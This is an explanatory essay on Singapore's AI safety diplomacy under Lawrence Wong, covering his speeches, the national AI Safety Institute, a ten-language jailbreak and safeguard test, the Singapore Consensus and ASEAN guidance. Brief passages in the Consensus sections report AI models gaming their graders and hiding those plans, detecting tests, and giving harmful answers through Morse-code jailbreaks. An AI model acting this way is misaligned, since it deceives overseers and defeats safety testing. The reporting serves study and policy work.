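# Lawrence Wong on Singapore's international role in AI safety

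## Wong's argument for what a small state can do about AI

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, argues that a state too small to build the largest AI models can still help make AI safe by becoming a partner that others trust. In 2023, when he was deputy prime minister and finance minister, he gave the two speeches that best set out his views on AI. He became prime minister in May 2024, still runs the finance ministry, and has chaired the National AI Council since February 2026. The council gives the country's AI agenda its strategic direction, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*.

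Singapore is a city-state of about 750 square kilometres that depends on trade and has close ties to the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Wong declines to pick a side. In November 2025, in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum Gala Dinner*, he said that Singapore judges each issue by its own national interest, and that its position will sometimes match the American one and sometimes the Chinese one. He said the same of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members include Singapore. He said the region had once been an arena for proxy wars and its members did not want it to become one again.

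A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks; Britain and Singapore each have one. A convener is a state that brings other parties together to talk or agree, whether or not it has power over them. Wong calls Singapore a "reliable and trusted partner". "Trusted convener" would be a fair summary of the role he wants for Singapore, but the phrase does not appear in his main speeches on AI. At the Bloomberg dinner, he used the noun for ASEAN, which he said has "pulling power as a convener".

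### The ATxSummit keynote of June 2023

On 6 June 2023, Wong gave a keynote at ATxSummit, the invitation-only summit of Asia Tech x Singapore, the Singapore government's annual technology conference. The official text, *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2023 (ATxSG)*, is about the digital economy, with a few paragraphs on AI. Wong wanted that economy to be more interconnected, trusted and inclusive. He discussed AI as part of trust, after fraud, cyberattacks and the rules for moving data across borders.

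His worries at that point were mostly about misuse: biased decisions, falsehoods, scams that are hard to detect, and foreign influence operations. He also asked "how much control over decision making should an AI have", and mentioned that some people had called for a pause to AI research, without calling for one himself. He answered that "no single person, organisation, or even country, will have all the answers", so everyone would have to work out the guardrails together. Singapore's contribution would be practical tools. In 2019 it had published a Model AI Governance Framework, a set of guiding principles for developers, and in 2022 it had launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their AI products against international principles.

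Wong did not make his argument about small states in this speech. He mentioned size only once, as an advantage, remarking that a small country can more easily coordinate employers, unions and workers for retraining. But the passages on payments and data already show the method he would later recommend for AI, which is to start with the partners who are ready, make the systems work together, and add others later. Singapore had linked its real-time payment system, PayNow, to Thailand's and India's systems, and hoped to build from there to links across Southeast Asia. It had also signed Digital Economy Agreements with five countries while working towards one for the whole of ASEAN.

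Wong does not appear to have spoken at ATxSummit since this keynote. Heng Swee Keat, then a deputy prime minister, opened the 2024 edition (*DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2024*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave the opening addresses in the next two years (*Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* and *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*). President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the head of state, spoke at the opening dinner in 2025, and Teo quoted his phrase "broad coalition of the willing" the next morning. The President's phrase is much like Wong's own references to like-minded countries and willing partners. In 2026 the President was guest of honour at the gala dinner, Indiplomacy (2026) reported.

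### The speech of December 2023

Wong made the fuller case six months after the keynote, on 4 December 2023, when he launched the country's second National AI Strategy at a conference in Singapore. Most of the speech, *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, is about growth. He wanted to more than triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, attract companies' AI centres, and fund research on AI that is responsible, resource-efficient and better at reasoning. His argument about Singapore's place in the world is scattered through the speech.

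Wong's argument starts from the premise that Singapore "cannot compete with the major powers in assembling raw computing power." He said it would aim for enough to serve its own research and industry. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of computing power, so a state without it has no leading developers of its own to regulate.

Wong then argues that governance for AI "ought to be global", ideally, because AI is decentralised and used everywhere. "You only need one model to fail", he says, for the knock-on effects to reach the whole world. If that is right, a small state cannot protect itself by writing good rules at home, because its safety also depends on how companies in other countries build and test their models, and it has no authority over those companies.

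Wong said that countries increasingly see AI as a zero-sum game that will give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. He said "We accept these realities" and, rather than propose an end to the rivalry, asked only that competition not distract companies from the larger questions about where AI is going. Like-minded countries could still come together and shape the rules, he said, and Singapore should be "a reliable and trusted partner on AI innovation and governance".

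He named several ways of doing this. Singapore would make its governance framework interoperable with those of other countries, as it had begun to do with the United States. It would do joint research, including with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, and support wider forums such as the United Nations and the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group of about 108 small countries. A later example from Teo shows how interoperability works. By May 2025 Singapore had mapped its enhanced AI Verify testing framework, requirement by requirement, onto the comparable framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that operates in both countries can then meet its obligations in both with less duplicated work. Neither government has to change its rules, which is a large part of the appeal for a state that lacks the power to change other countries' rules.

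The argument is weakest where it moves from global risk to rules among like-minded countries. If one failed model anywhere can do harm everywhere, those rules don't cover the most important case, a failure in a model built by someone who did not join. Wong's answer in 2023 was little more than that something is better than nothing, though he later developed a better one.

The same speech contains his best-known positions on regulation. He said governments had largely taken a laissez-faire approach to social media and now "everyone is paying the price", in cyberbullying, damage to young people's mental health, and misinformation, so leaving AI alone would be a mistake. He also opposed strict regulation now, because AI is a very general technology whose uses nobody can predict, and regulators could not keep up. For example, he thought licensing AI systems only on proof that they were harmless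 was "very likely to stifle and to choke off all potential innovation".

In this remark, Wong objected only to requiring proof of harmlessness for a licence, a condition that hardly any useful technology could meet. He did not rule out licensing AI in general, or making developers of the most capable models pass safety tests before release. He proposed instead regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products in a controlled setting, and "guard rails", which he did not specify, to keep the experiments from causing systemic risks.

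That omission matters because elsewhere in the speech Wong warned that a model may work well 99% of the time and still cause disaster in the remaining 1%. Learning by experiment suits small, reversible harms, but it suits much less well a single failure with effects around the world, which is the risk his case for global governance depends on. If regulators cannot foresee how people will use AI, as he argues, they also cannot easily know which guard rails would hold.

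### From Tianjin to the Press Club

As prime minister, Wong has mostly talked about AI in speeches on other subjects. In June 2025 he spoke at the "Summer Davos", the World Economic Forum's meeting in Tianjin, China. His prepared remarks, *Opening Remarks by PM Lawrence Wong at the 2025 'Summer Davos'*, express, without mentioning AI, his general worry that small countries have limited options and bargaining power, and risk being marginalised as global rules weaken.

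AI came up in the discussion afterwards, which his office published as *PM Lawrence Wong at the Q&A Segment of the 2025 'Summer Davos'*. Asked how Singapore would stay at the forefront, Wong said "let's not get too obsessed with what is happening at the cutting edge". He recalled that in the 1980s, when his family could not afford a computer, the government put computers in community centres so that everyone could get used to them. He wanted AI to spread the same way, to every worker and small company. He again used the words "reliable and trusted partner", this time about Singapore's relations with America and China generally, so the phrase applies to his foreign policy as a whole, including AI.

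Wong's more important idea at Tianjin was "flexible multilateralism". He gave the example of digital trade, where Singapore, Japan and Australia had started talks on e-commerce rules among members of the World Trade Organization. After five years, more than 70 countries had agreed on a first set. When the moderator objected that many partial agreements make a "spaghetti bowl", Wong conceded the concern and asked what the alternative was. He argued that doing nothing would not produce a new system, and that a group of willing countries could start building one so long as others could join later. At the Bloomberg dinner that November, he gave a second example to show that "great things can start from small places". A trade pact that began among four tiny economies grew to include the United States as a prospective member, and went ahead without it when Washington withdrew.

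This is the better answer to the problem of countries that stay out, because they may join once they see that the rules work. But it may work less well for AI than for trade. Members of a trade pact gain from trading with each other even if the largest economy never joins, so the pact is worth having at every stage of its growth. An agreement on the safety of frontier models among countries that build none protects its members very little until the builders take part. In the meantime, such a group can produce tests, standards and research that the builders may decide to use.

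At the March 2026 Bo'ao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, Wong named the safe and responsible use of AI, along with climate change, as a problem that only collective global action can solve (*PM Lawrence Wong at the 2026 Bo'ao Forum for Asia*). He said that consensus had become far harder to find and that "we cannot afford to wait for every country to move together". He expected overlapping coalitions, each working on its own problem. But he also called China's active participation in talks on AI governance "critical to building international consensus". He seems to think that the coalition of like-minded countries from 2023 would now need a great power from outside it to join.

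Wong had less room to make this argument at the summits of autumn 2025. On 1 November, at the APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, he told the other leaders that Singapore "can't ourselves develop the best leading-edge AI foundation models" and would concentrate on applications in finance, logistics, healthcare and advanced manufacturing. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong's Visit to Gyeongju* (2025) contains the full text. His three proposals were to retrain workers, build trust and keep data flowing across borders. To support the second, he cited the AI Verify Foundation, a standards body with over 170 members including Google and OpenAI, and the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research. He said "we convened leading experts" to write the list, the closest he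 comes to calling Singapore a convener. For the G20 summit in Johannesburg three weeks later, the ministry's *Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong's visit to Johannesburg* (2025) gives a one-line summary: countries should share expertise and strengthen partnerships on digital transformation, including AI.

Wong discussed AI and the law in most depth on 13 May 2026, at a youth event for the 200th anniversary of Singapore's legal system. In *PM Lawrence Wong at SGLaw200 Youth Forum* he said that AI was advancing faster than legal systems could adapt. He asked whether the developer, the author of the algorithm, the company that deployed the machine or the user is accountable when an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis or a self-driving car kills someone. He did not answer, but he insisted that questions of responsibility, fairness and justice "cannot be delegated entirely to algorithms".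 Later in the speech he said that a small country needs a working system of international rules, and that Singapore can help shape one only together with others. His examples were the UN Charter and the law of the sea. He did not apply the point to AI, though the reasoning is the same.

On 8 June 2026 Wong took questions at the Singapore Press Club without a prepared text, so the wording comes from press reports. According to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026), he said that building the biggest and best frontier models was "not our competitive advantage", and that Singapore should be an "AI application hub" where companies test models in real conditions and then scale them up. He called agreement between the United States and China on AI governance "a tall order" in the near term, but found it encouraging that the two presidents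 had discussed AI safety at their recent summit. He was cautious about the relationship in general, describing it as one of "mutually assured disruption". Mothership's *PM Wong says US & China in 'mutually assured disruption' dynamic* (2026) also reported that he was adapting the Cold War term for nuclear deterrence to a contest in which restrictions by either side leave both worse off.

By November 2026, Wong was taking the same approach to AI safety as to trade. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he accepted that competition for technological leadership was inevitable but said that economies could still work together on AI safety and responsible use (Yew, 2026, *Lack of consensus should not be excuse for inaction, says PM Wong*). He said countries should "allow willing partners to move ahead, demonstrate what works", and remain open to others joining (AsiaOne, 2026, *Asia-Pacific nations must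 find new ways to co-operate*).

Wong's main points are the same across the speeches: Singapore cannot match the great powers, both laissez-faire and heavy regulation are mistakes, and small groups should start where large ones are stuck. His ambition for Singapore to build AI has shrunk, or at least become more precise. In 2023 he spoke of computing limits but still hoped for a place "amongst the pace-setters in AI". In his budget speech of February 2026 he said that Singapore "will not seek to compete in building the largest frontier AI models", as MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported. He now seeks "willing" rather than "like-minded" partners, which allows for countries that share an interest in safety and little else, and China has moved from the background to a necessary participant. The most distinctive premise of 2023, that one failed model can hurt everyone, is missing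 from the official texts from Gyeongju, Bo'ao and the law forum, where safety is one shared problem among several. His signature in September 2026 on the Call for Control, a joint statement on frontier models led by Norway and Finland, suggests that he still held that premise.

### Is the talk of trust a sales pitch?

Singapore wants AI companies to invest, and a reputation for trustworthiness helps to attract them. A sceptic can therefore say, with ample support from Wong's own words, that his language of trust serves the economy first and safety second, if at all. Wong hopes that Singapore will be a "reliable and trusted partner", and says in the same sentence that this will attract others to work with it. In the 2026 budget speech, quoted in Tech Edition's *Budget 2026 positions AI as a strategic advantage for Singapore* (2026), he called Singapore a potential "trusted hub" where companies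 and researchers would develop, test and deploy AI. Teo was more direct at that year's ATxSummit. She told the technology firms in the audience that the domestic market alone might not deserve much of their attention, and that what made Singapore compelling was its global network and "our track record for trusted technology adoption". At the same summit she announced collaborations with OpenAI, NVIDIA and Google, two of which build frontier models. IMDA, the government agency that hosts the event, describes the collaborations in its release *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026).

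The government does not deny the economic motive, but says that its economic and safety aims support each other. Teo said in 2025 that "good governance enables and encourages innovation" because clear expectations, guardrails and competent regulators assure people that they are protected from harm, which gives them the confidence to adopt AI. Wong made the same connection in his 2023 keynote, when he asked how to develop trustworthy AI and so win wide acceptance for it.

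This is a good reply for many kinds of risk. A bank or hospital will not keep using a system that leaks personal data or makes up facts, and a hub known for selling such systems would lose business. Caring about its reputation can also make a partner more reliable, because it has something to lose by cheating, so the fact that Singapore profits from being trusted is not evidence that it is untrustworthy.

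The reply fails where safety and adoption conflict. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would fall mostly on other people, which is the kind of failure Wong described in 2023 when he argued for global rules. The reply also doesn't cover measures that would make AI safer by slowing its release, which a country courting AI companies has some reason to oppose. Wong's remark on licensing is the clearest case in his speeches where he had to weigh safety against innovation, and he favoured innovation, though he was arguing against an extreme version of the rule. Teo said at the 2025 summit that the world was in a race against "powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI". Those incentives act on the companies Singapore wants to attract, and a hub that depends on these companies for income faces some of the same incentives. In May 2026 the Singapore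 government's *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of the national strategy, declared the country already established as a "credible partner on both AI innovation and governance". Signed contracts support the claim about innovation, but the claim about governance depends on what Singapore has done with other states and with researchers, especially where it had nothing to sell.

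## The AI Safety Institute and the Singapore Consensus

On 21 May 2024, days after taking office, Wong joined an online leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit as a follow-up to the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. The session produced a joint text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Its eleven signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

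The signatories made few enforceable commitments. They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, and said they would "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research through networks between these institutes. They also recognised that national rules for AI should be interoperable, which was already Singapore's approach. The most practical result was an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which they agreed to work towards an international network of publicly backed institutes. The UK government said this would include sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

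No Chinese official signed the declaration. Chinese representatives took part in the summit's ministerial session and signed a separate statement there, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*. The network that grew out of Seoul therefore included the United States but not China. Singapore, which declines to pick a side between the two, had a reason to look for a second channel.

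No transcript of Wong's remarks at the session appears to be public. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the agenda but none of his remarks. Japan published a summary of its leader's message, *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (2024). The closest substitute for Wong is The Korea Times' (2024) report of a phone call the day before, in which he told South Korea's president that he hoped for closer cooperation on AI. His predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, had argued at Bletchley that the conversation on AI safety "cannot just be amongst the few", because small countries would also bear the risks (remarks printed by Indiplomacy).

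### The institute and its network

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing body at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute the day after the leaders' session (Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)). Lam Kwok Yan, a computing professor at the university, runs both the centre and the institute, according to his profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (2025).

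According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre and IMDA share the technical work, while IMDA, as the responsible government agency, also develops baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre through a $50 million grant that began in October 2022. The grant predates the institute by more than a year and also pays for research on data sharing and digital trust, so it does not measure Singapore's spending on AI safety. IMDA is also charged with developing the digital economy, so it courts the companies whose models the institute might test.

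*About us*, an early description from the Digital Trust Centre, lists safe model design and governance among the institute's interests, but the institute's best-documented work is testing. It tests how models behave in different languages and cultures, and how safely AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) behave. It worked with South Korea's institute to study whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to check whether an AI model that grades other models' answers is consistent across languages. Language testing is a sensible speciality for a small state because it needs fluent speakers more than computing power.

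Singapore also co-leads the testing track of the international network (GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*). The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, a larger group tested models in ten languages in February 2025, and a third exercise in July 2025 covered agents. Singapore also signed a memorandum on AI safety with Britain in November 2024, during a visit by Teo (GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*).

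### A test in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise of February 2025 and published a first account that month, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests work as well in other languages as in English.

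The institutes started with about 700 English prompts in five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. They translated the prompts into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The Singapore institute then ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using Moonshot, its open-source testing tool. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not. People fluent in each language also rated the answers, and their ratings overrode the model's where the two differed.

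On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. They were particularly weak against jailbreaking in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, the English results were worse than those in several other languages.

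The results for the automated judge may matter more, because institutes cannot test many models in many languages if people must read every answer. The judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model's answer advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample would need, and the judge passed it as factual.

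Vij and colleagues rightly call these findings indicative, since they reported a single run per language and most languages had few reviewers. Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright safeguards under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright there had expired in 2016. The report also does not identify which model got which score, so nobody can use it to choose the safer one. Both models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so Singapore could test them without a company's permission, which it would need for an unreleased frontier model. Neither was among the most capable models of its day.

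The main finding does have support from Singapore's red-teaming challenge, which used a different method. People from nine countries tried to make AI systems misbehave, and they succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a survey of national practice, singled out the exercise for praise.

The sharpest outside criticism of the joint tests is about who did what. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified the role of all ten member institutes in the three exercises. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but there is no record of it running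 a model in either. Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The criticism is awkward for Singapore because in May 2026, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that smaller countries "should not merely be passive consumers" of technology made elsewhere. In this network, however, Singapore is one of the powers, and Kenya depends on others' tools and decisions. In Singapore's defence, Canada, a rich country, did not run models either, and Adan and colleagues say they cannot tell from the records whether such roles were chosen or imposed. Moonshot and the prompts of the language test are also public, so a member with enough computing power could repeat that test by itself. Adan and colleagues still recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least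 one part of the work. Singapore, as a co-lead, could propose this.

The network may be losing momentum. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### How researchers wrote the Singapore Consensus

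Singapore's second channel was through researchers and included China. It began with the December 2023 conference where Wong launched the national AI strategy. Teo (2025) recalled in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that the participants drew up 12 questions about the future of AI. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, was only about safety. The organisers held it while about 8,500 people were in Singapore for a major machine-learning conference, which made it much easier to gather the right researchers.

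More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended. A planning committee of eight had already written a draft, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their main source was the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. They also used research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute, among others. All participants received the draft, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

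The contributors took part as individuals, so the listing of someone from OpenAI or Tsinghua does not show that either institution agreed to anything. Two of the five writing coordinators were officials of IMDA, which was also involved in the hosting. The organisers limited the scope to technical research on general-purpose AI. They left out policy research, which includes the questions on which governments disagree most, such as who may inspect whose models.

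The document has three parts. The first is about assessing risk, where a basic problem is that testers cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. The second part is about building systems that are trustworthy from the start. A system trained to score well may learn to cheat on the scoring. In one case a model looked for loopholes in how its programming work was marked, and when its developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide the plans. The third part is about monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong. This is generally difficult because the people in charge may be slower or less capable than the system they oversee.

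Song and colleagues also argue that rivals have reason to share some safety research, because it gives its owner almost no competitive advantage, while an accident or a malicious user can hurt everyone, including the company's competitors. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. They suggest sharing thresholds for unacceptable risk, some evaluation methods, and records of serious incidents, among other things. In October 2026, Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He apparently did not link it to the Consensus.

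The argument is sound but incomplete, and it fits Wong's 2023 warning that one failed model could affect the whole world. Some safety research is harder to share. Song and colleagues accept that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to publish. Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, so a company has a commercial reason to keep that work to itself. The comparison with aircraft also leaves out that Boeing and Airbus answer to regulators who can ground their planes, while AI developers face no international equivalent.

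### What changed in the 2026 edition

More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in July. The steering committee grew from eight members to fourteen. The Chinese contributors to the first edition came mostly from universities and research institutes. The second edition also lists people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. Both editions list people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union's AI Office. Neither appears to list anyone from a US federal agency, and most of the American contributors came from companies, universities and non-profits.

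The biggest structural change is a fourth research area, societal resilience, meaning how well a society copes when prevention fails. In 2025 this was a subsection of the third area. Bengio and colleagues promoted it because misuse had grown sharply, above all in cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. They also give much more weight to open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can strip out many of its safeguards. Priorities for these models include keeping dangerous material out of the training data and, before release, retraining a model for harm to see what it could do.

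The first edition described current systems as not yet capable enough to escape human control, but Bengio and colleagues write that by 2026, abilities and behaviour that undermine control have become a major challenge to safety testing. They cite a test of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. Remarks that it was being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence. This is a problem for safety institutes, because a model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test.

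A companion report on agents comes closer to practical guidance. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. For each, it describes industry practice and relevant rules from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The 2026 edition also sorts its research priorities by policy area, although Bengio and colleagues say it is "not a policy document".

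### What the meetings led to

Governments have welcomed the Consensus without adopting it. A month after the first meeting, Teo chaired a closed roundtable of ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations. According to her account in Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), participants acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations, which does not commit them to anything. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, called it a "living document", and a second edition has followed.

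There is less evidence that the Consensus has led to new research or funding. Teo said in May 2026 that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects the Consensus had prioritised, but she named no donor, sum or project. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, whose staff contributed to the 2026 edition, ran a three-month research fellowship from that September with mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan. It offered up to US$30,000 of computing per project. The fellowship is the kind of joint work the Consensus calls for, but the hub's announcement, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, does not present it as a result of the Consensus. The joint tests cannot be credited to the Consensus either, because two of the three came before it and the institute network organised all of them.

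Singapore has clearly succeeded in getting people to attend. Researchers from rival American and Chinese companies worked on one text and put their names to it, at a time when their governments agreed on little about AI. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, described the country as a "neutral hub" for this work. Singapore's share of the credit is less clear, because Bengio and others already worked together on the International AI Safety Report, and a large conference had brought many researchers to the city anyway. Still, more Chinese companies attended the second meeting than the first, which is some evidence that participants found the first worthwhile.

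Bengio and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about the exercise in the 2026 edition. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If they are right, agreeing on what to research next is useful but does not address the main reason that models fail in public. Incentives and accountability are matters for governments, and the organisers left such matters out of the Consensus so that researchers could agree.

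Wong's part was small. He spoke at the first conference in 2023, and Teo opened the 2025 and 2026 meetings. Wong cited the Consensus to other leaders at the APEC summit in November 2025. On an official visit to Seoul straight afterwards, he and President Lee Jae Myung announced a partnership that included an agreement between IMDA and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, as BABL AI's *Singapore and South Korea Forge Strategic Partnership to Advance AI Safety* (2025) reported. IMDA and the researchers produced the Consensus, and there is no sign that Wong chose its participants or priorities.

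## Guidance for ASEAN and other small states

Singapore has also helped write advice on AI for its neighbours and for small countries elsewhere. In his December 2023 speech, Wong said an ASEAN guide would come out the following February, while Singapore was chairing the region's digital ministers. The ministers endorsed the guide on 2 February 2024 at a meeting in Singapore. All ten countries then in ASEAN attended, and China, the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea sent observers, according to *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, a commentary by the consultancy The Asia Group.

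### What the ASEAN guide asks for

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is mainly for companies that build or use "traditional" AI, the kind that predicts, sorts or recommends. Its advice covers four areas and is based on seven principles, including fairness, privacy and human accountability. A company should put someone in charge of AI risks, for example an ethics board, and decide how much control people keep over the system's decisions. It should check its data for bias and monitor the system after release. It should also tell customers when it is using AI and let them ask a person to review any decision that seriously affects them.

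The guide's five recommendations for governments are to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools for responsible AI and educate the public. They do not include passing a law on AI. The guide is voluntary for companies and does not override any national law.

Most of the ASEAN guide's advice to companies comes from Singapore's framework, first published in January 2019. The second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), covers the same four areas in almost identical words. ASEAN evidently worked from this edition, because two of the guide's four headings match ones that PDPC changed in 2020. ASEAN expanded PDPC's two guiding principles to seven, sorted AI systems into three levels of risk, and added the recommendations to governments. Singapore also supplied two of the six case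 studies, both from its public sector, and the guide recommends its AI Verify toolkit among other tools.

### One recommendation in practice

For example, to follow the guide's recommendation on human control, a company first writes down what it wants from the AI system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. It then estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, and places the system on a grid with those two axes to help it choose between three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", the system only recommends and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can take over. With a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone. The company records its reasoning and reviews the choice as the system changes.

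Suppose a hospital wants AI to suggest diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis can do severe and permanent harm, so a doctor should make the final decision. The doctor also needs to know which factors, such as age or blood pressure, led to the suggestion. ASEAN warns that people who review the output of a usually accurate system get into the habit of clicking "approve", so the hospital has to give doctors enough time to disagree.

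Two companies in Singapore used the same method to decide how much human oversight their AI needed and reached different answers. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank put a human over the loop for a model used to detect money laundering. Grab, a ride-hailing company, left people out of the loop when matching drivers with passengers. It makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, too many for anyone to check, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone.

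The method has two weaknesses. Companies estimate their own risks and nobody outside has to check, so a company in a hurry can decide that its risks are low. The guide is also unclear about harm that is severe but unlikely, or likely but minor, because it classes a system as high-risk if harm is severe "and/or" likely. Read literally, that would include a shop whose software often recommends the wrong groceries, although PDPC sensibly uses a shop like this as an example of a system that needs no human in the loop. ASEAN's wording is an improvement for the rare but disastrous failures Wong warned about in 2023, because it puts them in the high-risk group. PDPC has no general rule for them beyond advising that people should be able to take over a safety-critical system or shut it down.

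### Generative AI and the regional bodies

In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers added a supplement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers the same nine areas as Singapore's framework for generative AI, which IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) summarises. ASEAN (2025) addresses the supplement's recommendations only to policymakers at the regional level, but Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that member states are free to take up the ideas.

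Some of the proposals are useful groundwork. ASEAN could agree on what counts as an AI incident, borrowing definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Any reporting duties could then depend on how serious the failure was. Without a shared definition, reports from different countries would be hard to compare, which would be a problem for the incident-reporting pilot Wong proposed in October 2026. ASEAN could also develop tests in the region's languages and agree on a list of preferred testing tools. The supplement features Moonshot, the Singaporean tool used in the ten-language exercise.

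The supplement has much less on frontier models. ASEAN lists the risks that they could help someone make biological weapons or escape human control under "for future consideration", and reports a broad consensus that current systems could not escape control. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus shows that this judgement is out of date.

The ASEAN working group on AI governance is responsible for following all this up, and Singapore's IMDA chairs it, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. ASEAN set up the group in Phnom Penh in March 2024, as the guide had recommended, and in January 2025 the ministers gave it the job of coordinating all of ASEAN's main AI initiatives.

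Malaysia leads the newer ASEAN AI Safety Network. The region's leaders, including Wong, agreed to create it in a declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help countries develop safeguards. The leaders left ministers to work out its operating rules and funding, with Malaysia preparing the proposal (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026).

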